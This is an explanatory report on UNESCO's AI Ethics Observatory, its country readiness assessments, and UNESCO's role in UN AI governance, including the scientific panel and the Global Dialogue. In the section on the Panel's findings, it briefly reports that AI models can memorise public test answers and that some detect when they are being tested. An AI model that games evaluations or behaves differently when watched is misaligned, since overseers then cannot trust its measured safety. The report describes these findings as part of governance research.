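# The UNESCO AI Ethics Observatory and its place in United Nations AI governance

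## What is the UNESCO AI ethics observatory, and what does it do?

UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory is an online platform that collects and publishes research, examples of good practice, and studies of how ready individual countries are to govern artificial intelligence ethically. UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, opened it with several partners in February 2024. It is meant to help governments carry out the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding standard that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. The Observatory has no authority over states or companies.

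UNESCO is based in Paris and had 193 member states when they adopted the Recommendation. Besides the Observatory, its AI work includes advising governments, holding a regular forum on AI ethics and serving in the joint secretariat of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### What the Recommendation obliges a state to do

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) requires very little of states in law. In it, the General Conference, the assembly of UNESCO's member states, recommends that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures suit their own constitutions. A government that does nothing breaks no treaty and faces no penalty. Lawyers call such standards soft law.

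A member state may leave the Recommendation unapplied, but it should account for having done so. Under UNESCO's constitution, as the United Nations (1953) quoted it, every member state "shall report periodically" on what it has done about the General Conference's recommendations. States still have to do this for some recommendations. In an evaluation of its culture work, UNESCO (2024) noted that all member states must report on three culture recommendations, although none is legally binding. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reports that Audrey Azoulay, who led UNESCO in 2021, announced that it would also ask states for regular reports on AI ethics.

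When UNESCO presented the Recommendation, journalists raised the fact that it was not binding. According to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), officials replied that member states realise the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction. This reply addressed political will but not enforcement. Later, while preparing the Observatory, UNESCO made the better argument that the Recommendation has its own chapter on monitoring and comes with two practical tools, one for assessing countries and one for assessing AI systems.

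The text starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It then gives ten principles for putting these values into practice, including fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability, safety and human oversight. Some of the guidance is specific. For example, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and humans should make the final decision in matters of life and death. The text also sets tasks for governments in eleven policy areas, which cover fields such as data, gender, labour markets and health. States should ensure that harm from AI is investigated and redressed, and should not grant AI systems legal personality.

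Under the monitoring chapter, states "should" evaluate their own AI ethics policies credibly and transparently, but they make no firmer commitment. UNESCO offers to help by providing assessment methods and by collecting and sharing research, statistics and updates on progress. The Observatory does much of this collecting and sharing.

### The launch and the parts of the platform

UNESCO launched the Observatory at the second Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, at Brdo in Slovenia. It developed the Observatory with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropic funder. Chile, Senegal, Brazil and Morocco were the first countries to share their assessments, according to Queen Mary University of London's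 *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory*. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reported that UNESCO's deputy head was still promising to explore how to turn ethical principles into practice when the fourth forum opened in September 2026.

*Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory*, published by Malta's digital innovation authority (MDIA) at the launch, describes the platform's contents. Governments use the readiness assessment to examine their own preparedness. Outside experts contribute research, case studies and policy proposals to the AI Ethics and Governance Lab. A "Global Hub" holds country profiles and worldwide statistics on reported AI incidents, national AI strategies, private investment and patents. This description dates from 2024, and the platform may have changed since.

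Two further parts of the Observatory were still only planned in November 2024. Werner (2024), in *Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide*, reported that the partners were building an open directory of civil society organisations and designing a shared workspace for UNESCO's expert networks, including the Business Council for Ethics of AI and Women4Ethical AI. A third network, AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, which UNESCO launched at the same forum as the Observatory, is a pool of consultants, academics, officials and private-sector specialists. Governments can call on them for policy advice, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*.

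UNESCO released its readiness assessment method in December 2022, fourteen months before the Observatory opened. UNESCO's field offices produce the country studies with national teams, and the results appear on the Observatory. Werner also wrongly describes the method as the Observatory's own.

### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) lays out a model sequence that each country can adapt to its circumstances and budget. A government may ask for an assessment, or UNESCO's headquarters and field offices may identify a candidate country. UNESCO then seeks high-level political backing, so that ministries will cooperate, while it sets up a national stakeholder team. Ideally that team includes the ministry in charge of AI, several other ministries, UNESCO's regional office, academics, civil society and someone from business.

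A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and compiles its answers. In Chile, the firm Foresight Consultancy did this, working with the government and UNESCO for a year. In India, the law firm Ikigai Law took the role alongside the government's IndiaAI Mission, and the report drew on consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

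The work begins with a launch event, which UNESCO uses to train the national team and agree on a plan. AI Spectrum India reported that Kazakhstan held its event in May 2026 with around 80 participants from government, universities, companies and civil society.

The team then completes a questionnaire, which opens with general questions, such as which ministry is responsible for AI and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services. The rest covers five dimensions, with both qualitative and quantitative questions. The qualitative questions mostly concern laws and policies. If a country has a national AI strategy, the team must also establish whether it has a budget and an implementation plan, whether women and minorities helped to write it, and whether anyone has checked that it works. The quantitative questions cover figures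 such as the share of people with electricity, the number of AI doctorates per head and the distance to the nearest data centre. Public datasets supply many of these figures, and the team can correct them or substitute local data. The team should cover every category but need not answer every question.

In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) gave examples of what the assessments had found in each dimension.

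| Dimension | Subjects of the questions | A finding UNESCO reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | AI regulation, data protection, procurement, online safety | Chile: weak coordination between ministries on data, and no policy on AI and the environment |
| Social and cultural | Equality, public trust, environment, health, culture | Senegal: women make up fewer than 30% of science and technology students |
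| Scientific and educational | Research spending, AI talent, schools, courses in AI ethics | South Africa: 15% of people have basic digital skills, against about 44% worldwide |
| Economic | Jobs, business spending on AI, investment, exports | Indonesia: research and development receives 0.2% of GDP |
| Technical and infrastructural | Internet access, data centres, standards, official statistics | Kenya: 17% of the rural population has internet connectivity, against 44% in towns |

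Several of these figures would appear in any general study of a country's development. UNESCO counts them as part of readiness because a country without electricity, statisticians or trained officials cannot do much with a principle of transparency, even if it adopted the principle sincerely. The drawback is that many pages of a readiness report can be about matters only loosely connected to ethics.

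Halfway through the assessment, the team may hold a workshop to find missing data. At a final workshop, it presents a draft report to a wider group for comment. Countries check the work in different ways. In Ukraine, a committee that includes companies and international organisations guides the project and validates its key milestones, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*. UNESCO then publishes the final report through the Observatory. The report includes a roadmap of institutions to build or strengthen, which UNESCO draws up in consultation with the government. UNESCO does not rank countries, but it hopes they will share their experiences. A country can later repeat the assessment to measure its progress against the roadmap.

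### The ethical impact assessment

The readiness assessment examines a country, while UNESCO's other tool, the ethical impact assessment, examines a single AI system. If a welfare ministry wanted software that flags suspicious benefit claims, a readiness assessment would establish whether the country has a data protection law and whether its officials have the skills to oversee such a purchase. An ethical impact assessment would examine whom the software might wrongly flag, how a claimant could challenge the result, and whether the ministry should use AI for this at all.

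The Recommendation says governments should set out a procedure for these assessments, particularly for public authorities. Assessors should identify benefits as well as risks, with special attention to vulnerable people, workers' rights and the environment. Developers should test systems that threaten human rights before putting them on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary, and monitoring should continue while the systems are in use. The Recommendation also calls for outside review and, where appropriate, publication.

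UNESCO links the two tools at the readiness study's final workshop, where the national team learns about the impact assessment and discusses whether the country should adopt it. The European Commission is funding UNESCO's pilots of both tools in 18 countries.

### An example: El Salvador

El Salvador presented its readiness report in 2026, which UNESCO had prepared with the country's National Artificial Intelligence Agency. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, the findings are mostly favourable. The assessors credited the country's rules on data protection, cybersecurity and AI governance with improving its position in regional indicators of readiness. They also found that the state already uses AI or related digital tools in health diagnostics, automated legal processes and the large-scale digitisation of government records. Schools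 are also introducing AI tools.

The priorities that accompanied the report show that the authorities want to reduce unequal access to the technology, draw more people into science and engineering education, and spread the benefits to the countryside as well as the cities. El Salvador's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026 contains the same priorities.

That overlap could mean that the assessment shaped the strategy, or equally that one agency worked on both and wrote down what it already intended to do. Digital Watch's summary does not show which, and it mentions no weakness in the country's laws or in how the state uses the systems it has deployed. Chile's assessment was less favourable to its government. Besides the gaps in the table, it found little information on how technology affects children, women and sexual minorities.

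### How many countries have taken part

Published country counts differ because they come from different dates and count different things. When Chile's report came out, UNESCO said it was working with more than 50 countries. Werner reported more than 55 participants in November 2024. For 2024, UNESCO claimed to have helped 60 member states bring the Recommendation's principles into law and policy, which is a broader category than running an assessment. The latest total, from UNESCO in 2025, is over 70 countries where the assessment was "currently being implemented". More countries, including Kazakhstan, have begun since.

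Two other numbers can cause confusion. All 193 member states adopted the Recommendation, but that does not show how many are carrying it out. The Group of Friends of the Recommendation, a separate alliance of supportive governments, also has more than 70 members.

UNESCO's total does not distinguish assessments that have just begun from those that are finished or published. The projects listed in its 2025 submission give some idea of the scale. The McGovern Foundation had paid for assessments in 15 countries over three rounds, Japan for 24, and the European Commission for the 18 pilots, which makes 57 if no country appears twice. Some were still under way. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which runs a separate series of national AI assessments, gives a clearer count. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) reports 26 completed and 10 more in progress.

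UNDP's work overlaps with UNESCO's. For example, UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), available on its website, takes UNESCO's Recommendation as its starting point.

### Limits of the method

Participation is voluntary, so the Observatory's reports are not a representative sample of countries. A government that does not want to discuss its use of facial recognition, for example, can decline to take part. UNESCO could hardly have required participation when the standard itself is voluntary, and it designed the exercise as a service to interested states. Nothing can be inferred about a country from its absence, however, and a published report does not certify good conduct.

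A more serious problem is how close the assessors are to the government they assess. Ministries sit on the team that answers the questions, the project depends on high-level political support, and the roadmap reflects the government's priorities. UNESCO's safeguards are the independent consultant, the seats for academics and civil society, and the concluding workshop. It also points to open publication and to a peer review at its 2025 forum. These checks are real, but their strength will vary a good deal between countries, since a civil society representative can object to a flattering draft more freely where the press is free. The manual also does not require an outside body to verify the answers, and an independent international expert joins only "as needed".

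The questionnaire also gives a lot of weight to documents. A country can have a strategy, a data protection law and an ethics commission and still deploy harmful systems. UNESCO anticipated this, so many questions have a follow-up about whether a law or policy has proved effective. But if nobody has evaluated the policy, the answer is "no", and the assessors learn little more about its effects.

Each report also describes a single moment in a field that changes quickly. UNESCO says the process is cyclical and countries can ask for a new assessment. Reassessment is voluntary too, so a report may stay on the Observatory long after the conditions it describes have changed.

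There is little evidence that the assessments have changed policy. UNESCO gave Chile recommendations for updating its national AI policy, and El Salvador's strategy shares its priorities with the assessment. These facts are encouraging, but they do not show that either government did something it would not otherwise have done. Showing that would require comparing each roadmap with the laws and budgets that followed. The Recommendation provides for a similar tool, a way to evaluate AI ethics policies before and after they take effect, but in its 2023 manual UNESCO treated only the readiness and impact assessments as the core of its programme. Its third round of McGovern funding is to pay for a synthesis of the completed assessments, follow-up work with countries and revisions to the method.

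## What did the UN advisory body and the Global Digital Compact leave to UNESCO?

The UN advisory body and the Global Digital Compact left UNESCO to continue its existing work of setting ethical standards and helping governments prepare for AI. The advisory body also proposed supporting roles for UNESCO in several new institutions, but neither its report nor the Compact put UNESCO in charge of one. The institutions that followed belong to the central United Nations, whereas UNESCO is a specialised agency with its own members, budget and governing conference.

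### The advisory body and its diagnosis

On 26 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months to recommend how the world should govern AI. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They could propose a new international agency for AI, but their terms of reference required them to avoid duplicating existing forums, work through existing UN organisations where possible and "fully respect current UN structures".

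*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, described gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To show the gap in representation, the body counted which countries took part in seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, such as the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The seven G7 countries took part in all of the initiatives. 118 countries took part in none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group.

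That count left out UNESCO's Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, as the advisory body disclosed in a footnote. The omission was reasonable if the aim was to show how selective the other initiatives are, but few if any countries would have scored zero with the Recommendation included. Elsewhere in the report, the advisory body concedes that a couple of UN initiatives are exceptions to its complaint.

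UNESCO's standard is weaker on implementation. The advisory body found that commitments on AI seldom lead to results, because nobody holds governments and companies to account and many countries lack the money, skills and computing power to act. "Compliance rests on voluntarism," it wrote. Compliance with UNESCO's Recommendation is also voluntary, though the advisory body did not single out UNESCO.

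The complaint about coordination was partly about the UN itself. The advisory body listed 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 more documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. They had developed "without an overarching strategy". One reason the body gave was that each agency deals with its own kind of ministry, so no agency could cover AI comprehensively. UNESCO deals with ministries of education, science and culture, ITU with telecommunications ministries, and the International Labour Organization with labour ministries.

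This is the main argument for new central bodies, and it explicitly includes UNESCO. The readiness assessments weaken the argument a little because they involve ministries UNESCO doesn't usually work with, but UNESCO has to secure those ministries' cooperation separately in each country.

### Seven recommendations, and what the Compact took from them

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* on 22 September 2024, three days after the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published its report. The Compact covers digital technology outside the military domain, including AI. In a set of draft slides with the same title as its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the advisory body listed what the Compact had taken up.

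| Recommendation | What the advisory body proposed | What the Compact did, according to the slides |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. | Committed states to establish a panel |
| Policy dialogue | Governments and others would meet twice a year to compare policies and discuss serious incidents. | Committed states to start a dialogue alongside existing UN meetings |
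| Standards exchange | Standards organisations, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps. | Called on standards organisations to collaborate |
| Capacity development network | UN-affiliated centres would offer training, computing power and data. | No equivalent listed |
| Global fund | A fund would help countries that could not otherwise obtain computing power, data and testing tools. | Asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options that take the proposal into account |
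| Data framework | A UN process would draw up principles and model agreements for AI training data. | Called for cooperation between countries on representative data sets |
| AI office | A small office under the Secretary-General would support the other bodies and coordinate the UN's work on AI. | Asked for a proposal for an office on digital cooperation |

In the Compact, states committed to creating only the panel and the dialogue, which they approved in principle while leaving the details to be negotiated. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Pacto Digital Global*. The proposal for a fund was scaled back the most. The advisory body had estimated that building AI capacity would need between $350 million and $1 billion a year, partly in kind, but the Compact asked for voluntary funding options and set no sum.

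The advisory body recommended an AI office, but states asked for a broader one that would coordinate digital matters across the UN and absorb the existing Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. This became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The envoy's office had housed the advisory body's secretariat, and the envoy, Amandeep Gill, was one of the body's 39 members. The office therefore had an interest in the outcome, but that does not discredit the recommendation, which the other members could well have reached without Gill.

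The wording of these commitments, as quoted in the slides, does not mention UNESCO. The panel is to draw on "existing national, regional and international initiatives", the Secretary-General is to consult "the United Nations system" about money, and the new office is to work closely with "existing mechanisms". UNESCO can claim to be covered by each of these phrases, but so can ITU and UNDP.

The advisory body's decision not to recommend an international AI agency may have mattered more to UNESCO than what it did recommend. The body considered an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but concluded that nobody had yet made the case for one and that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Such an agency could have become a much stronger rival to UNESCO than a small coordinating office.

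### The jobs the advisory body gave UNESCO

The report mentions UNESCO often, though many mentions are in lists and footnotes. It gives the most specific role to UNESCO's readiness assessment, which the advisory body called "a key tool" for helping states carry out the Recommendation. Governments could keep using the assessment to find their gaps, and the proposed network of training centres would then help fill them.

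This division of labour was sensible, because a roadmap that recommends training officials or buying computing power is of little use to a government that cannot afford to do either. But the advisory body's own list of what the Compact adopted does not include the network. UNESCO's half survived because it already existed, while the other half came to depend largely on voluntary finance and whatever help individual agencies and donors could offer.

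In its other roles UNESCO would be one agency among several:

- With ITU and the AI office, it would help staff the team supporting the scientific panel.
- It could lend staff to the AI office and would jointly lead a steering committee with that office, ITU and the UN's trade and development body.
- It would join the standards exchange, to help bring ethics and human rights into technical standards.
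- In the policy dialogue, it could contribute on "ethics and governance capacity", while other UN bodies dealt with human rights law, technical standards and military AI.

The advisory body also named UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI as one of several specialised meetings that could feed into the UN's discussions.

The Recommendation itself plays a smaller part. The advisory body wanted to anchor AI governance in the UN Charter, human rights law and other agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. A footnote to that argument cites the Recommendation as an example of a non-binding commitment, at the end of a long list of treaties and declarations.

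### Where the proposals overlap with the Observatory

Neither the recommendations nor the chapters explaining them mention the Observatory, which had opened seven months earlier. The advisory body suggested that the AI office could curate a repository of AI laws, policies and institutions from around the world. The Observatory's Global Hub already covered some of the same material, but the advisory body named the OECD's existing effort as the repository's partner.

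The office's possible first-year tasks included reviewing AI policy worldwide and mapping the organisations involved. By then, UNESCO and its partners were building a directory of civil society groups. Having both collections may be justified, because UNESCO produces a readiness report only where a government cooperates, whereas an office in New York could collect published laws from every country. But the group did not make that case, and it should have, because it had been instructed to avoid duplication.

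The scientific panel overlaps with the Observatory much less. It would study the technology, including what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and where scientists disagree, while the Observatory mainly studies countries. For example, the panel might report that AI had made a certain kind of fraud much cheaper, while a readiness assessment would show whether a particular state had a law against it and officials able to investigate. The two come closest in policy research, because the Observatory publishes experts' proposals and the advisory body wanted the panel to report on major gaps in governance. The advisory body also wanted the panel to reach its findings independently, whereas ministries help to write the readiness reports.

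The capacity development network would have helped public officials govern AI, as UNESCO and its AI Ethics Experts Without Borders do. But it would mostly have given researchers computing time and training data, run test environments and paid for fellowships, which are outside the Observatory's field.

### How UN agencies already coordinated

UN agencies had a forum for AI well before the advisory body met. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Artificial intelligence* traces it to October 2020, when a board committee set up an inter-agency working group led jointly by ITU and UNESCO. Nearly 50 entities joined the group. In 2022 it turned UNESCO's Recommendation into principles for the UN's own use of AI, and the board, which brings together the heads of UN organisations, endorsed them. The UN thus applied UNESCO's standard to itself more directly than the advisory body later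 applied it to the proposed institutions.

The group's other major product was the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). Two of the board's committees had asked for it in October 2023, the month the advisory body began work. The working group surveyed 45 UN entities, interviewed ten of them and identified more than 50 laws and other instruments relevant to AI. It shared early findings with the advisory body's co-chairs that December. The programmes committee also spoke with a member of the advisory body when it took up the draft (UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 2024).

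The white paper recommended building on what the agencies already had. It described the Recommendation as "a comprehensive framework" and urged the UN to present its tools as one toolbox. It also called on the UN to "scale up observatories on AI" so that countries could learn from one another. This is much stronger support for work like the Observatory's than anything in the advisory body's report.

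The advisory body took the same inventory as evidence of piecemeal growth, whereas the agencies had presented it as a strong foundation. Both had a point, since a list of 50 instruments shows that the UN has expertise and also that nobody planned them as a whole. But the working group expressly did not assess the quality of the instruments, so its paper cannot show that they work. Its members, with UNESCO as co-leader, were also describing their own activities, and they had as much interest in the conclusion as the envoy's office had in a new central office.

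The advisory body's complaint has some support, because UNESCO and UNDP were still running separate series of national AI readiness assessments years after the inter-agency working group began. The group can share information and agree on common papers, but it has not merged the two programmes.

The group's original mandate ended in October 2025, but its work continued. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* describes it as a "stable institutional coordination mechanism" with more than 50 members and ITU and UNESCO as its joint secretariat. The UN therefore has two coordinators for AI: the agencies' working group and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which is part of the Secretariat and covers digital policy generally. The Compact's instruction to work closely with existing mechanisms does not specify which should lead where their work overlaps.

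### Did the centre of UN work move away from Paris?

These texts show that the new bodies use UNESCO's staff and services, but they are weaker evidence that the bodies build on UNESCO's standard, the Recommendation. The advisory body wanted to keep the readiness assessments and offered UNESCO a part in most of its proposals. When the General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue, it asked the Secretary-General to draw on the working group in supporting them. However, the advisory body placed the Recommendation well behind the Charter and human rights law. The working group came closest to saying that new bodies should build on the Recommendation when it argued for using existing instruments, though applying its argument to the later bodies is an inference.

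The other reading is that the centre of UN work on AI moved from Paris to New York and Geneva. This is an inference from the advisory body's argument that specialised agencies are too narrow, its choice of an office close to the Secretary-General, and its suggestion that the dialogue begin alongside meetings in New York and Geneva. The body did not describe its proposals this way. If governments discuss AI as a whole at the UN, they have less reason to do so at UNESCO.

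UNESCO, in Paris, was less central than this reading suggests. Geneva-based ITU had led the UN's plan for building AI capacity since 2019 and had co-led the working group from the start. UNESCO also kept the Recommendation, the assessments and its forum. The larger change was that governments moved their general negotiations on AI from UNESCO, where they had drawn up the Recommendation between 2019 and 2021, to the General Assembly by 2024.

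## What part does UNESCO play in the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue?

UNESCO helps run the Panel and the Dialogue but controls neither. It reviewed candidates for the Panel, supplied three of the nine rapporteurs for the Panel's first report, and coordinated the Dialogue's first session with ITU. The Observatory's part is much smaller. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue lists it among the existing efforts the Dialogue builds on, but the Panel does not cite it.

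### What the General Assembly set up

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution settled the design of both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

| | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | Governments, companies, academics and civil society |
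| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Discuss cooperation and share experience on seven themes, from safety to open-source software |
| Output | One report a year, plus thematic briefs | A summary by the two co-chairs of each session |
| Limits | No policy prescriptions and no military AI | Two days a year at most, and no military AI |

States gave neither the panel nor the Dialogue the power to make rules, inspect companies or enforce governments' commitments. They may decide whether to continue both when they review the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

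The resolution does not name UNESCO. In it, states asked the Secretary-General to support the two bodies "within existing resources" by drawing on the whole UN system, including the inter-agency working group that UNESCO leads with ITU. They also encouraged the UN's specialised agencies to consider what the Panel and the Dialogue contribute when helping countries build AI capacity. Under the resolution, UNESCO is therefore supposed to learn from the new bodies, but they do not have to start from UNESCO's standard. One of the seven themes is clearly in UNESCO's field, the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI.

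### How the UN chose the Panel

An open call for the scientific panel produced more than 2,600 candidates. UNESCO, ITU and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, according to a statement by Guterres in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Guterres then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two members could share a nationality or affiliation, and employees of the UN system could not serve.

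The Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States requested the recorded vote and strongly objected to the Panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote "on such an important matter", according to the United Nations.

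The American objection came less than six months after the resolution creating the Panel had passed without a vote. Despite the objection, the Panel has two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. It also includes two experts from China.

UNESCO's part in the review gave it some influence over who reached the final list, but it has no formal authority over the members now in office. As UN experts on mission, they have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, whose listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder.

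UNESCO is not completely separate from the Panel. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists UNESCO's Prateek Sibal, Mariagrazia Squicciarini and Oleksandra Vereschak among the rapporteurs, but does not describe what they did. The Panel explains that its drafting staff, who came from the United Nations University, answered to it on content, but does not say whether the rapporteurs did too. However, it also states that it had full discretion over what went into the report, and the references give little sign that UNESCO steered it.

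### What the Panel found

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel. It first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Guterres said at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

A central finding is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose most of what government experts see. Models can memorise the answers to public tests, and some can detect when they are being tested. The Panel calls this an evidence dilemma, because governments need evidence before they make consequential decisions but may get it too late to act.

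The Panel also found that a few companies and countries dominate AI development. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. Companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. A country that relies on foreign models gains access to AI but can lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. The Panel therefore treats the "AI divide" as a gap in capacity, including skilled people and competent regulators, as well as in access.

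Several of the Panel's findings concern education and culture, two of UNESCO's traditional fields. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those using an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, and those using a tutor that gave guided hints did 127% better. In later tests, the ordinary chatbot's users underperformed, while the tutor's design reduced this harm. The Panel also cites errors in machine translations from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis", and another changed a patient's intravenous antibiotics to "insecticides".

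The evidence is much thinner on other questions, such as employment. Employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, but draws no firm conclusion about the labour market as a whole.

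### Which UNESCO work the Panel used

The Panel cites UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology once among 386 numbered references, alongside an OECD index, to support the point that a country's AI capacity has several dimensions. It does not cite any country's readiness report, the Recommendation or the Observatory. It does cite the Observatory on Information and Democracy, which is a different organisation. The Panel makes more use of UNESCO's research on particular subjects, including children's rights, AI in education and bias against women in language models.

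The Panel's omission of the Recommendation is understandable, because its job is to synthesise research and the Recommendation is a set of commitments rather than a finding. Its omission of the country assessments is harder to explain. The Panel complains that evidence about AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places, yet UNESCO had published studies of countries such as Senegal, Chile and Morocco. The Panel's members may have doubted these reports because ministries help to write them, or they may have run out of time, as they had only three months.

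The Panel's report also states, citing the UN's trade and development body, that 118 countries are "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The report should have qualified this figure, because it matches the advisory body's count, which left out the Recommendation.

The Panel's comments on governance challenge UNESCO, though they do not mention it. The Panel found that over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness and some measure only inputs. Standard ways of assessing capacity likewise count investments, training programmes and institutions. UNESCO's readiness questionnaire is partly open to the same criticism. The Panel's list of places where governments, developers and scientists already talk includes ITU's AI for Good summit but not UNESCO's Global Forum.

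The Panel may give UNESCO more attention later. It plans thematic briefs, and one possible subject is AI governance instruments and how to evaluate them. UNESCO's Recommendation and readiness assessments would be obvious material for that brief.

### How UNESCO helped prepare the Dialogue

UNESCO is more visible in the Dialogue than in the panel. It shares the Dialogue's secretariat with ITU, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Secretary-General's Executive Office. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat for the first session, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). But under the resolution, two co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary. In 2026 the co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

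UNESCO held at least two preparatory meetings at its Paris headquarters. The UN's events calendar lists the first, on 12 March 2026, as an *Informal Consultation with UNESCO Member States on the AI Governance Dialogue*. The second, an invitation-only meeting on 17 April, brought together governments, international organisations, academics, civil society and companies.

IRCAI, an AI research centre in Ljubljana that works under UNESCO's auspices, published an account of the April meeting (IRCAI, 2026). Participants wanted to move from principles to implementation without duplicating existing work. They asked for help with computing power, talent and the evaluation of AI systems, and for governance based on human rights. They also warned against a purely abstract debate in Geneva and suggested working groups or some other follow-up between the 2026 and 2027 sessions. IRCAI hopes to help carry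 out whatever the Dialogue starts, so it has an interest in the process, but its account records criticism as well as support.

UNESCO's academic network also took part. According to the American University of Paris's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Susan Perry and Claudia Roda, professors at the university who hold UNESCO Chairs, helped identify the Dialogue's main topics and draft the co-chairs' summary. Their role was presumably advisory, since the resolution gives both tasks to the co-chairs and the consultation took place before the Dialogue met.

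Alongside these meetings, the UN received 1,532 written submissions. ITU reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

The governments' choice of capacity-building suits UNESCO, because its readiness assessments are meant to help countries build capacity. But governments may not have been asking for more assessments, since capacity-building in the resolution also covers access to AI applications and high-performance computing. The other groups' preference for safety is harder to interpret, because "safety" can cover anything from a faulty medical chatbot to a loss of human control over AI.

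Some respondents did want the Dialogue to follow UNESCO's standard. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Joanna Bryson (2026), a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, praised the common understanding in the Recommendation and welcomed anything that "clearly continues in that vein". She wanted the Dialogue to treat AI as a designed product whose makers remain liable for it. Hers was one of more than 1,500 responses, so it is little evidence of how widely others shared the view.

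### What happened in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before AI for Good. The UN counted over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, was one of five speakers at the opening. In the statement ITU published that day, he called cultural and linguistic diversity humanity's greatest source of creativity and resilience, and wanted AI to strengthen it. The Panel's findings on neglected languages support this concern. But the statement does not mention the Recommendation, the readiness assessments or the Observatory, although the event was about AI governance, which UNESCO had been working on for years.

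The co-chairs reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces from their summary:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
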